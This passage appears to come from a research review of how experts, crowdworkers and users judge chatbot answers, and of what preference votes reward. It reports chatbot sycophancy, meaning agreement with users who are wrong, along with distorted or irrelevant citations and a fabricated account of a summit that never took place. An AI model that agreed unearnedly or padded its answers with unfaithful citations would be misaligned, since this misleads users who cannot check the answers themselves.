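Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared three experts with a varying number of crowdworkers on the same 21 questions about 200 conversations in which one party described a personal problem and the other offered support. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which can be read much like alpha. Each expert figure below is the median kappa of the three possible pairs of experts.

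| Question about the supportive replies | Expert with expert | Crowdworkers with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Do they express warmth, compassion or concern? | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Are they relevant and on topic? | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Do they try to explore the person's experiences? | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Do they offer practical support, such as advice? | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Would they make the person feel understood? | 0.60 | 0.20 |
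| Do they dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.12 |

On warmth and relevance, the crowdworkers agreed with the experts at least as well as the experts agreed with one another, though the comparison slightly favours the crowdworkers because it uses the experts' median, which is steadier than a single expert's rating. The crowdworkers did worst at recognising dismissive replies. In 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter was validating the person's emotions or showing understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. The crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, so a chatbot's score could rise just because its developer switched from experts to lay raters.

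A small gap between the lay and expert panels can result from disagreement among the experts. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) measured agreement about three aspects of emotional support: Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. Experts agreed with one another at 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40, and lay people agreed with them at 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41. The gap vanishes for Endorse because the experts agreed much less about it. A comparison therefore has to start with agreement within the expert panel, because without it a vague question can make lay raters look as good as experts.

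Expert opinion is a much better substitute for ground truth about a drug dose than about whether a reply made someone feel understood, because experts have no special claim to be right about another person's feelings. Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the people seeking support for some of their conversations. On six of nine questions, crowdworkers came closer to those ratings than experts did, with typical kappas of 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts. Kumar and colleagues caution that the support seekers and the crowdworkers may both have been generous, which would make their ratings similar even if the crowdworkers had no real insight.

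### The limits of expert judgment

Experts can be wrong on factual questions too, and knowing the source of an answer can affect their ratings. Three of the four physicians who sorted GPT-3's medical answers by accuracy also rated the doctors' replies, knowing which were which. They rated the AI's answers significantly lower than the doctors' on accuracy, strength and completeness, whereas six other physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference. Both groups were small, and they included different people, so knowing the source may not fully explain why their ratings differed. But Shekar and colleagues judged the lay participants against the verdicts of the physicians who knew the source. Some of the "low-accuracy" answers may have been better than their label, in which case lay people were less mistaken to accept them.

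Even experts can overlook errors. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, had ten scientists question an AI system about papers they had written themselves. The scientists assessed the answers first in their own way and then with a checklist of known types of error. All ten noticed missing content without help, but they were worse at catching subtle fabrications and faulty citations. Two mentioned missing references unprompted, and three did so when they worked through the checklist. The study had no comparison group that reviewed the answers a second time without the checklist, so the second look may explain some of the improvement. The result still suggests that an expert's first impression is a poor standard for judging whether an answer is correct, particularly its references.

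Some people recruited as experts may not be experts. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked 73 people to decide whether "they" in Reddit comments referred to a group, to anyone in general or to one specific person. Crowdworkers who had declared expertise in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, and those who hadn't were right 69.0% of the time. Local students chosen for doing well in linguistics classes scored 80.8%, although English was their second language. But there were only seven students, and their lead over the crowdworkers was not statistically significant. Labelling pronouns is also very different from judging a chatbot's answers. Still, a researcher who had relied on the self-declared experts would have paid for expertise without getting more accurate labels, and could have found this out beforehand with a short test on comments whose correct labels were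 known.

Pooling answers improved accuracy more than self-declared expertise did. The most common answer among the declared experts and the students was right 86.2% of the time, well above either group's average. A majority vote helps much less when people share a misconception, because a larger panel then only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

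## What people go by when they cannot check, and what helps them check

Someone who asks a chatbot which animal, other than a primate, first recognised itself in a mirror probably has no prior belief to compare the answer with. If the chatbot says "Asian elephants", nothing in the reply shows that bottlenose dolphins had done it five years earlier. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) used this question in an experiment because chatbots tend to get it wrong. A user who can't tell whether the answer is right can still see how long the reply is, how sure it sounds, whether it has references and how friendly it is.

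A feature of an answer, such as references, is evidence that the answer is right only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and gives references with 60% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. References then double the odds that an answer is right from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, so an answer with references is right 89% of the time. If the chatbot instead gives references with 60% of its wrong answers too, an answer with references is still right only 80% of the time, and a user who finds it more convincing because of them is making a mistake.

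### Length and stated confidence

Most participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues could not have answered the questions themselves, so they had little to go by except the models' wording. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers picked questions on which the models' own confidence ranged from low to high, and the models got between 50% and 63% of them right. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

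With the models' ordinary explanations, people told right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. Given one of each, they would have rated the right one higher about 59% or 60% of the time. The models' own confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so it contained useful information about errors that the explanations didn't convey. With GPT-3.5, people's confidence also differed from the share of correct answers by about 29 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too confident. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better calibrated than the rest.

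In a second set of experiments, 179 people read answers in nine styles, which combined three levels of stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with three lengths of explanation (long, short or none). Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, and short ones had 24 to 34. People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in answers with none. But long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the evidence leaned towards no real difference.

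People were also much more confident in an answer when it was worded as certain. That extra confidence was unjustified in this experiment, because the researchers had each question answered in all three tones, whatever the model's actual confidence. Relying on tone is still a reasonable habit, because "I'm not sure" from a human adviser is usually worth taking seriously.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the tone to the model's confidence by analyzing only the responses where the two already matched, such as "not sure" on a question where the model's confidence was low. With these responses, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, for all three models. Developers can therefore make a chatbot's tone informative, though at most as informative as the model's own confidence. Nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose tone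 always matched, and people who had learned to rely on one might respond more strongly.

The matching did not help people choose better answers on the multiple-choice questions. When participants in these experiments overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps most when people can look for a better one elsewhere.

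People respond to a confidence score much as they do to a confident tone. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites or do more research. Each verdict showed the AI's certainty as a percentage. People used 63% of the verdicts with a certainty above 50% and 47% of those below it, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that high certainty was equally common among right and wrong verdicts.

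### References

References look like better evidence than a confident tone because readers can open them, but many people seem to value them without doing so. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes comparing pairs of replies from chatbots that search the web. Voters tended to prefer longer replies and replies with more citations. Length mattered about half as much for simple factual questions.

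For about 800 of the conversations, the researchers had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. In their statistical model, supporting citations were associated with winning votes (coefficient 0.285), and irrelevant citations were associated almost as strongly (0.273). Voters seem to have rewarded citations whether or not they were relevant. But replies with many irrelevant citations may have appealed to voters for other reasons, such as covering more of the topic, and the researchers did not test this by adding citations to otherwise identical replies.

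Voters cared somewhat about which sources a reply cited. Replies that cited Wikipedia tended to get fewer votes, while those that cited social media and community blogs tended to get more. After reading some of the losing replies, Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question, or too old for a question about recent events.

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same liking for references in people who were supposed to be evaluating answers carefully. Three academics scored replies from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot had written each one. They tended to treat long answers and long lists of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. Some questions were traps, such as one about a summit on AI and democracy that never took place. Google's Gemini described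 the summit's outcomes and cited respectable sources on related subjects. Because the only evaluators were three members of the research team, the study can't show how common this habit is, but it suggests that academic training doesn't reliably prevent it.

Researchers judging answers about science had different preferences from the public voters. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons voted on by 102 researchers. A reply with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one whose citations were spread more evenly over more sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. Hou and colleagues held the variety of sources constant, so a higher count mostly meant citing the same papers repeatedly, which is easy to see as padding. The result is therefore not quite the reverse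 of what the public voters did. In a second, much smaller collection, the judges also marked down replies whose citations didn't match the reference list.

The number of references is an unreliable cue because chatbots often cite sources unfaithfully. According to *Verified Misguidance* (2026), 30.6% of the citations in answers from chatbots that search the web distort their source, and 27.1% lead to a source unsuitable for the subject. If distortions were independent of one another, a reply with six citations would have an 89% chance of containing at least one. Readers can catch a distortion by opening the source, but they have to know the field to notice that a faithfully quoted source is unsuitable.

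### Warmth and prior trust

Yazan and colleagues had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot, which was right on three and wrong on three. Some participants, chosen at random, saw neutral replies. The others saw the same replies rewritten in a warm style, which opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with an offer to explore the subject further. The style was therefore unrelated to whether an answer was correct. Everyone could look things up, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

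The chatbot's warmth probably made people readier to accept any answer, right or wrong. When the chatbot was wrong, people using the warm version had about twice the odds of choosing its answer. Yazan and colleagues emphasise this result because the effect on right answers was not statistically significant, but that effect only just missed significance and was almost as large (0.66 in log-odds, compared with 0.72 for wrong answers). In the fitted model, a typical participant's chance of accepting an answer rose from about 35% to 53% when it was wrong and from about 75% to 85% when it was right.

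When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its warmth, and four of those counted it against the chatbot. Asking users whether a friendly tone sways them is therefore unlikely to reveal whether it does.

People differed greatly in how often they checked. Eighty-two participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Participants checked right answers about as often as wrong ones, and warmth made no detectable difference. Of the factors measured, general trust in chatbots was the best predictor of checking. People with more trust were less likely to consult other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. They also accepted more of its answers, both right and wrong.

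People rated their trust in chatbots only after the last question, so it is unclear how much of this trust they had before the study. Someone who has just caught a chatbot making mistakes will probably report less trust. The same problem affects another finding, that people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its answers, including the right ones. They rated how hard the question was for the chatbot after choosing their own answer, and may already have found a source that contradicted it.

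Knowing about AI helped more than general suspicion. People who were more familiar with chatbots and the terms used to describe them found the right answer more often when the chatbot was wrong and, as far as the data could show, did no worse when it was right. They didn't check more often than other people, so they may have been better at judging what they found.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

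Developers can add explanations or sources to an answer to help users judge it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how these two additions affected whether people accepted right and wrong answers. They gave 308 people factual questions with two possible answers, along with replies from a fictitious AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Each reply gave the answer alone or with a one-paragraph explanation, three clickable sources, or both.

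| Theta's reply | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones because Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. On these questions, the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible.

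Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues report that the difference was not significant. Explanations also made people more confident when Theta was wrong, raising their average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7. An explanation can help readers who are able to find the flaw in it, but for everyone else it only adds more text in favour of the answer.

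Sources did better. Without an explanation, they raised acceptance of right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Much of the benefit probably came from reading them, although people opened a source in only 26% of the cases where they had any, and 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When people opened a source, they accepted 82% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, compared with 75% and 76% when they left their sources unopened. But people chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

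The sources in this experiment were also unusually good. They were real, relevant, and mostly accurate even when Theta's answer was wrong, so a reader who opened one had a fair chance of finding the mistake. Some participants said that simply having sources made an answer more credible, and sources raised people's confidence in their final answer even when Theta was wrong. Misleading sources might therefore do harm by reassuring users who never open them that a wrong answer is correct.

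Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but its figures of about 213 million people in Brazil and 430 million in South America put the share at about half. A contradiction is one of the few clues that readers can find without knowing the subject, but people still accepted 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained one, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations.

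This evidence comes from just three questions, which may have differed from the others in more than their explanations. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would also reject a right answer because of a careless slip in its reasoning. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions. Whether that would help depends on how often right answers also contain contradictions.

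### Evidence beside the answer

If few people follow links, developers can put the evidence next to the answer. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants could open two documents on the same screen as the AI's verdict. All but three participants opened at least one document, and 64 per cent opened both for every claim.

Participants used 73% of the AI's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, a much larger difference than Kim and colleagues found with sources. Everyone in the experiment had access to the evidence, so there is no comparison group to show whether it caused the larger difference. The task was also different, because someone who doubted a verdict could choose to do more research, which is easier than committing to the opposite answer.

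Warren and colleagues did vary the explanations. Some participants read why the AI reached its verdict, some read why it was more or less certain, and some saw only the verdict and the percentage.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |
| None | 73% | 36% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. People rated the explanations as more helpful than the bare verdict, and liked having them, but the explanations didn't detectably change how well they judged the verdicts. People given explanations also read less of the evidence; 55% to 57% of them opened every document, compared with 83% of those without an explanation. An explanation can save time, but a developer who measured only how helpful people found it would overestimate its effect on their judgment.

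According to Yazan and colleagues, Si and others found in 2024 that people checked claims faster with a chatbot's explanations than with Wikipedia passages, and were about as accurate overall. But when the chatbot was wrong, its explanations made people less accurate.

People have to judge evidence too, and they may again go by how it looks. Warren and colleagues removed the sources' names and told participants to consider the documents reasonably reliable. Some participants tried to guess where a document came from by its format and language. Some found a document more credible if it contained statistics, which a chatbot can quote from a poor source as easily as from a good one.

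### Asking another AI or searching the web

Users can also check an answer for themselves. In the experiment with the warm and neutral chatbots, participants who visited more AI sources, such as another chatbot or the AI summary in a search engine, were right more often. Visits to ordinary web pages made no detectable difference. Yazan and colleagues therefore suggest that a second AI tool can be a good way to check the first.

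People who consulted more AI sources accepted significantly more of the chatbot's right answers and slightly fewer of its wrong ones, though the decrease could be due to chance. But the researchers did not assign participants to consult another AI, and the advantage appeared only in comparisons between people. The same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual. This suggests people who use several AI tools were better at these questions for some other reason.

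The experiment's design also made web search unlikely to help. The researchers gave the chatbot, as its wrong answer to each question, the most common misleading answer they had found in search results. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress that lived in Nepal and India, and the chatbot's wrong answer was a mosquito. People who checked a wrong answer by searching could easily find a page that repeated it, and many seem to have accepted one matching page as sufficient confirmation. Searching should work better on questions where the web is mostly right.

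Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which people answered medical questions with an AI and could also search the web. Searching made people less likely to follow the AI blindly and improved their accuracy, but those with access to the AI were still less accurate overall than those without it, and they checked other sources less. Being able to search therefore doesn't guarantee that people will check an answer when they need to.

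### Chatbots that decline to answer

A chatbot can also spare users from having to judge some answers by withholding those that are likely to be wrong. Suppose it would answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, but it declines to answer 150, 100 of which it would have got wrong. A user who accepts every answer will then accept 750 of the 800 right answers (94%) and 100 of the 200 wrong ones (50%). The difference between the two rates rises from zero to 44 percentage points without the user checking anything.

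This benefit would shrink if withholding some answers made people distrust the rest. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. The 455 participants each made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. For each decision, they picked an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when it judged its advice beneficial. For this group, the AI replied "No advice available" on two of the middle decisions, chosen at random.

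On the last two decisions, both groups received advice. Among the roughly 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest, 38% of those who had always received advice accepted it, compared with 53% of those whose AI had sometimes declined to give it. Among the less confident participants, the figures were 73% and 68%. That small fall could be due to chance, but the more and less confident participants clearly responded differently to an AI that sometimes declined to give advice.

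Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that people who consider themselves experts grow tired of weighing advice against their own judgment, and that an AI that sometimes gives no advice lets them rest. Another possible reason is that confident participants were reacting to being contradicted more often. On the two decisions where one group got no advice, the AI told the other group to pick a different option, even if they had already chosen a good one.

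The experiment can't show whether abstention helps people reject wrong answers, because each decision had two good options and the AI always recommended one of them. Some participants who accepted its advice were only swapping one good option for the other. Lay users are more like the less confident group, and the results give no reason to expect that abstention will make them more likely to accept the answers that remain. It would benefit them mainly by keeping them from seeing wrong answers.

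### Testing whether an aid works

An aid helps people judge answers only if it improves discrimination, the gap between the share of right answers they accept and the share of wrong answers they accept. A warning that lowers both shares by 20 points makes people more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

To run the test, a researcher shows people right and wrong answers with and without the aid, assigned at random, and compares the gap between how often they accept right and wrong answers in each condition. This takes more data than comparing two acceptance rates, because the result depends on four. If people accept about 70% of answers, the researcher would need roughly 660 judgments of each of the four kinds to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in the gap. The exact number also depends on how much people differ, because each person normally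 judges several answers.

How often people end up with the right answer is simpler to measure, but it depends heavily on the chatbot's accuracy. The next table uses the acceptance rates that Kim and colleagues measured, on the assumption that they would stay the same with a more accurate chatbot. Each question had two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer ended up with the right one.

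| Theta's reply | People right if Theta is right 50% of the time | People right if Theta is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 51.5% | 74.2% |

When Theta is right half the time, sources alone work best. When it is right 90% of the time, explanations alone work better than sources alone, because they persuade people to accept more answers, and most of those answers are correct.

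Accepting more answers may be good advice for someone using a very accurate chatbot. But an aid that works by persuasion stops helping when the chatbot is wrong, and users cannot tell when that is. A developer should therefore report both acceptance rates and test the aid on the kinds of question the chatbot often gets wrong.

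## Looking for agreement and accuracy in human preference data

Experiments on lay judgment rarely involve more than a few thousand people. Preference data contain far more judgments, which researchers can search for signs of what voters reward. A vote records only which reply won, so researchers have to describe how the replies differ and then work out which differences correlate with winning.

### Breaking votes down into features

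Take two replies, A and B, to the same prompt. The researcher compares them on each feature of interest, such as truthfulness, agreement with the user, length or warmth. The score for a feature is +1 if A has more of it, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are level. A logistic regression then predicts the vote:

probability that A wins = σ(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ)

Each x is a score, each a is a weight that the regression estimates from the votes, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns the sum into a probability. A sum of zero gives 50%. If the weight for agreement is 0.24, a reply that agrees more with the user and matches the other reply on every other score wins 56% of the time.

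Researchers call this the effect of agreement "all else equal", and it can differ from the share of votes that agreeable replies win. Suppose voters care only about length and pick the longer reply 60% of the time. If the more agreeable reply is the longer one in 700 of 1,000 pairs and the shorter one in the other 300, it wins 420 of the 700 and 120 of the 300. That is 54% overall, even though no voter is rewarding agreement. A regression that includes length would give agreement a weight of zero.

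The adjustment can also remove too much. If a reply seems kind because it agrees, holding kindness equal hides part of agreement's effect. When two features usually occur together, the regression may also attribute one feature's effect to the other. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), which applies a similar model to language models' own choices, gives this as one reason why its regression estimates differ from the raw win rates.

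In the earlier example, a person with a cold wants an antibiotic, and one reply corrects them while the other recommends amoxicillin. With invented weights of 0.20 for truthfulness and 0.24 for agreement, the correct reply scores 0.20 − 0.24 = −0.04 and wins 49% of the time. If the user had doubted that antibiotics help, the correct reply would also agree with them, and it would win 61% of the time. So although these voters reward truth, they choose the correct reply only about half the time when the user is wrong. The calculation assumes that agreement is worth the same whether the user is right or wrong, which may not be true of real voters.

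### Truthfulness and agreement in HH-RLHF

Sharma, Tong and colleagues used this method in 2023 to look for sycophancy in votes. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a collection of crowdworkers' votes that Bai and colleagues had made at Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-4 then compared the replies in each pair on about two dozen features. It judged which reply was more truthful, meaning objectively correct. For agreement, it judged which reply better matched the preferences, biases and beliefs the person had stated and, separately, which better matched those the person had implied. It could also rate the two replies as equal.

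All else equal, matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest predictors that a reply would be preferred. Truthfulness also raised a reply's chances. The effects were modest, and no feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and also tried dropping individual features. Agreement always ranked near the top, though an authoritative tone sometimes ranked above it. Their reported effect for agreement combines the stated and implied versions because the regression couldn't reliably separate them. This may give agreement a slight advantage in the ranking, since every other feature is based on one question.

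The label for agreement also covers more than sycophancy. If someone asks for a vegetarian recipe, a reply that respects this preference counts as agreement, but it isn't sycophantic.

The regression predicted 71.3% of votes in a test set, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same collection (roughly 72%). The remaining votes seem hard to predict by any method. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) tried ten language models on HH-RLHF, and in the standard set-up none reached an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. They also found that single features had weak effects alone but influenced the predictions in combination.

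Truth may matter more when people vote on reasoning. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) found that correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors of which explanations people preferred. But plausibility is separate from correctness, and a wrong explanation can be very plausible.

### Whether the user was right

Sharma and colleagues estimated a single effect of agreement across all conversations, so their result doesn't show whether voters rewarded agreement with people who were wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined this with their automated grader, which assesses the user's claim before it assesses the reply. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three collections and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. This left 18,060 from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena (Arena's former name) and 10,964 from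 Community Alignment, the collection of individual opinions from annotators in five countries. Those annotators had chosen among four replies, so the researchers compared each chosen reply with the other three, which gave 32,891 pairs.

The grader rated every reply on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating what they had said. The main result is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. For HH-RLHF, this margin is 35.5% minus 24.9%, or 10.6 percentage points.

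| Collection | Winner more agreeable | Level | Winner less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak. The margins are small partly because the two replies were so often equally agreeable, which reflects the replies rather than the voters. When the replies did differ, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Sharma and colleagues' largest effects, with other features held equal, correspond to a win rate of about 56%. The two papers therefore differ more in how they describe the effect than in the size they report.

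They differ more about its meaning, because the margin depends on what the user had claimed.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

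In HH-RLHF, the margin was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and only 3.4 for invalid moral ones. Part of the apparent reward for matching users' beliefs, found earlier in the same dataset, was therefore probably a reward for agreeing with users who were right. Sharma and colleagues controlled for truthfulness, but only as well as GPT-4 could judge it. When GPT-4 missed an error in the losing reply, the regression could attribute the other reply's win to its agreement with the user instead of its accuracy.

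Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that voters' preference for agreement is often largest where agreement is appropriate. This describes HH-RLHF better than Chatbot Arena, where the largest margin in the table, 23.4 points, is for invalid moral claims. That number may be imprecise. The paper includes any group with more than 100 comparisons, and with 100 comparisons, half of them ties, chance could easily shift a margin by 14 points in either direction. The margin of −2.3 in Community Alignment may be no different from zero. The grader also appears to have classed each conversation by its worst claim. Chatbot Arena conversations contained 2.5 claims on average, so the invalid claim in a conversation about morals may not have been the moral one.

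A stricter test counts only replies that the grader flagged for inappropriate agreement or pushback. Winning replies were more likely than losing ones to contain inappropriate agreement, but only by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Most pairs again couldn't show a preference, because in at least 80% both replies had this fault or neither did. The next table leaves out those pairs.

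| When only one reply had the fault | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply with inappropriate agreement won | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| Reply with inappropriate pushback lost | 59% | 74% | 61% |

Voters did not reject most of the replies that wrongly agreed in any of the three collections, as they would have if they had cared only about truth. In HH-RLHF, the percentages in the two rows are similar, as they would be if voters had cared only about agreement and picked the more agreeable reply in both cases. In the other two collections, voters rejected unfair challenges more often than they chose unearned agreement, which suggests that accuracy also mattered to them. The comparison is rough because a blunt attack on a true claim is easier to notice than a missing correction, and the replies were not matched for length or tone.

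*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared winning and losing replies in four datasets. It used the requests for advice in LMSys, UltraFeedback and PRISM, and a random sample of 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF.

| Replies that | Advice: winners / losers | HH-RLHF: winners / losers |
|---|---|---|
| Validated the user's feelings | 38% / 33% | 5% / 4% |
| Avoided giving clear guidance | 58% / 54% | 47% / 41% |
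| Accepted the user's framing | 18% / 19% | 55% / 55% |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant but small, at 1 to 6 percentage points. There was no significant difference in accepting the user's framing, the behaviour most relevant to someone who asks for the best antibiotic for a cold. Voters seem to have liked sympathy and tact, but they showed no general preference for replies that left the user's assumptions unchallenged. However, Cheng and colleagues didn't separate false assumptions from sound ones, and UltraFeedback's ratings come from a language model, not people.

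*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found the same slight lean towards agreement in the winning replies in the preference data of three openly documented models, but traced most of the models' sycophancy to earlier stages of training. The lean therefore doesn't mean that voters are the main reason chatbots are sycophantic.

### Whose question the voter is judging

The people who voted in these collections had different tasks. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose replies as if the requests were their own. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on replies to their own questions. Community Alignment's annotators gave their opinions for a study of how values differ between people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a Chatbot Arena voter may pick the reply they personally like, while someone taking part in a study of values may think more about how a chatbot should behave. This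 could explain why the margin for invalid moral claims was 23.4 points in one and slightly negative in the other.

The results for stakes fit this idea too. From low to high stakes, the margin for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, and stayed below 2 in Community Alignment. Perhaps people want more reassurance when a serious problem is their own and become more careful when they imagine somebody else's, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't test that explanation.

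The margin also varied with whether the user seemed open to criticism. When a Chatbot Arena user made a valid claim, the margin was 21.8 points if they seemed closed to disagreement and 13.4 if they seemed to welcome it. When the user was wrong but seemed open to correction, it was −3.5. People who invite correction may well reward it, though the −3.5 margin is small enough to be due to chance.

The collections differ in content as well as role. Claims about the user's own character or abilities appeared in 37% of Community Alignment conversations, compared with 10% in Chatbot Arena and 13% in HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF was mostly factual and had a larger share of valid claims than Chatbot Arena. Language doesn't seem to explain the contrast, because the margin in the English part of Community Alignment was only 0.7 points.

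Nationality might matter more. Among Community Alignment's American annotators, the margin was 10.1 points for invalid factual claims and −14.2 for contested claims about the user's character. Neither number is precise, because each is based on fewer than 400 pairs and every vote produced three pairs. But the margin for the whole collection may be near zero because opposing preferences cancel out, not because voters are indifferent to agreement.

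To isolate the effect of the instructions, a researcher would have to randomly assign voters to groups and show every group the same replies, asking one group to play the user and another to judge how a chatbot should behave. None of these collections does that. Until someone does, a developer who changes the instructions should expect the votes to change too, but can't predict by how much.

Sharma and colleagues also tested people who were judging a stranger's mistake. They wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and had five crowdworkers choose, without looking anything up, between a reply that explained the error and a persuasive one that endorsed it. The crowdworkers had no stake in the user's opinion and usually preferred the truthful reply, but they did so less reliably for the harder misconceptions, which they couldn't always see were false.

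### Labels from language models and beliefs that nobody recorded

In both main studies, language models supplied the labels. GPT-4 judged which reply was more truthful, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader judged whether the user's claims were valid. A language model can make the same mistakes as the voters. If a crowdworker and GPT-4 both take a fluent falsehood to be true, the analysis counts the vote as favouring the more truthful reply, which would make voters look better at recognising accuracy than they are.

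Labels of agreement raise a different problem, because the model has to infer which of the user's beliefs matter. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), human annotators marked about 20% of the known facts about a user as relevant to a given request, while language models marked 40% to 60%. A model that overestimates relevance may also label a response as agreeing with implied beliefs that no voter noticed.

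Both teams checked their labels. Sharma and colleagues inspected GPT-4's labels by hand and got similar results with Claude 2. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared their grader with the majority view of three team members on 299 replies, and the two matched on 275. In all 24 mismatches, the grader labelled the reply as inappropriate agreement and the majority did not. When the researchers tried three language models as graders, any two of them agreed on which reply was more agreeable in only 54% to 61% of pairs. Yet all three produced a positive margin in every collection, between 7 and 11 points for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and between 1 and 4 for Community Alignment. The direction of the margin is therefore much more reliable than any single label or any margin based on a small group.

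A fixed list of features can also miss what voters cared about. For example, Sharma and colleagues' list included conciseness but not length. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) describes a way to find features in the pairs instead of choosing them beforehand. A language model proposes a description of each feature based on the five pairs that show it most strongly. Another model then uses only that description to try to identify which reply in each of 100 further pairs has more of the feature. The researchers keep only descriptions that pass this test. They used the method on choices by language models, but it could work equally well on human votes.

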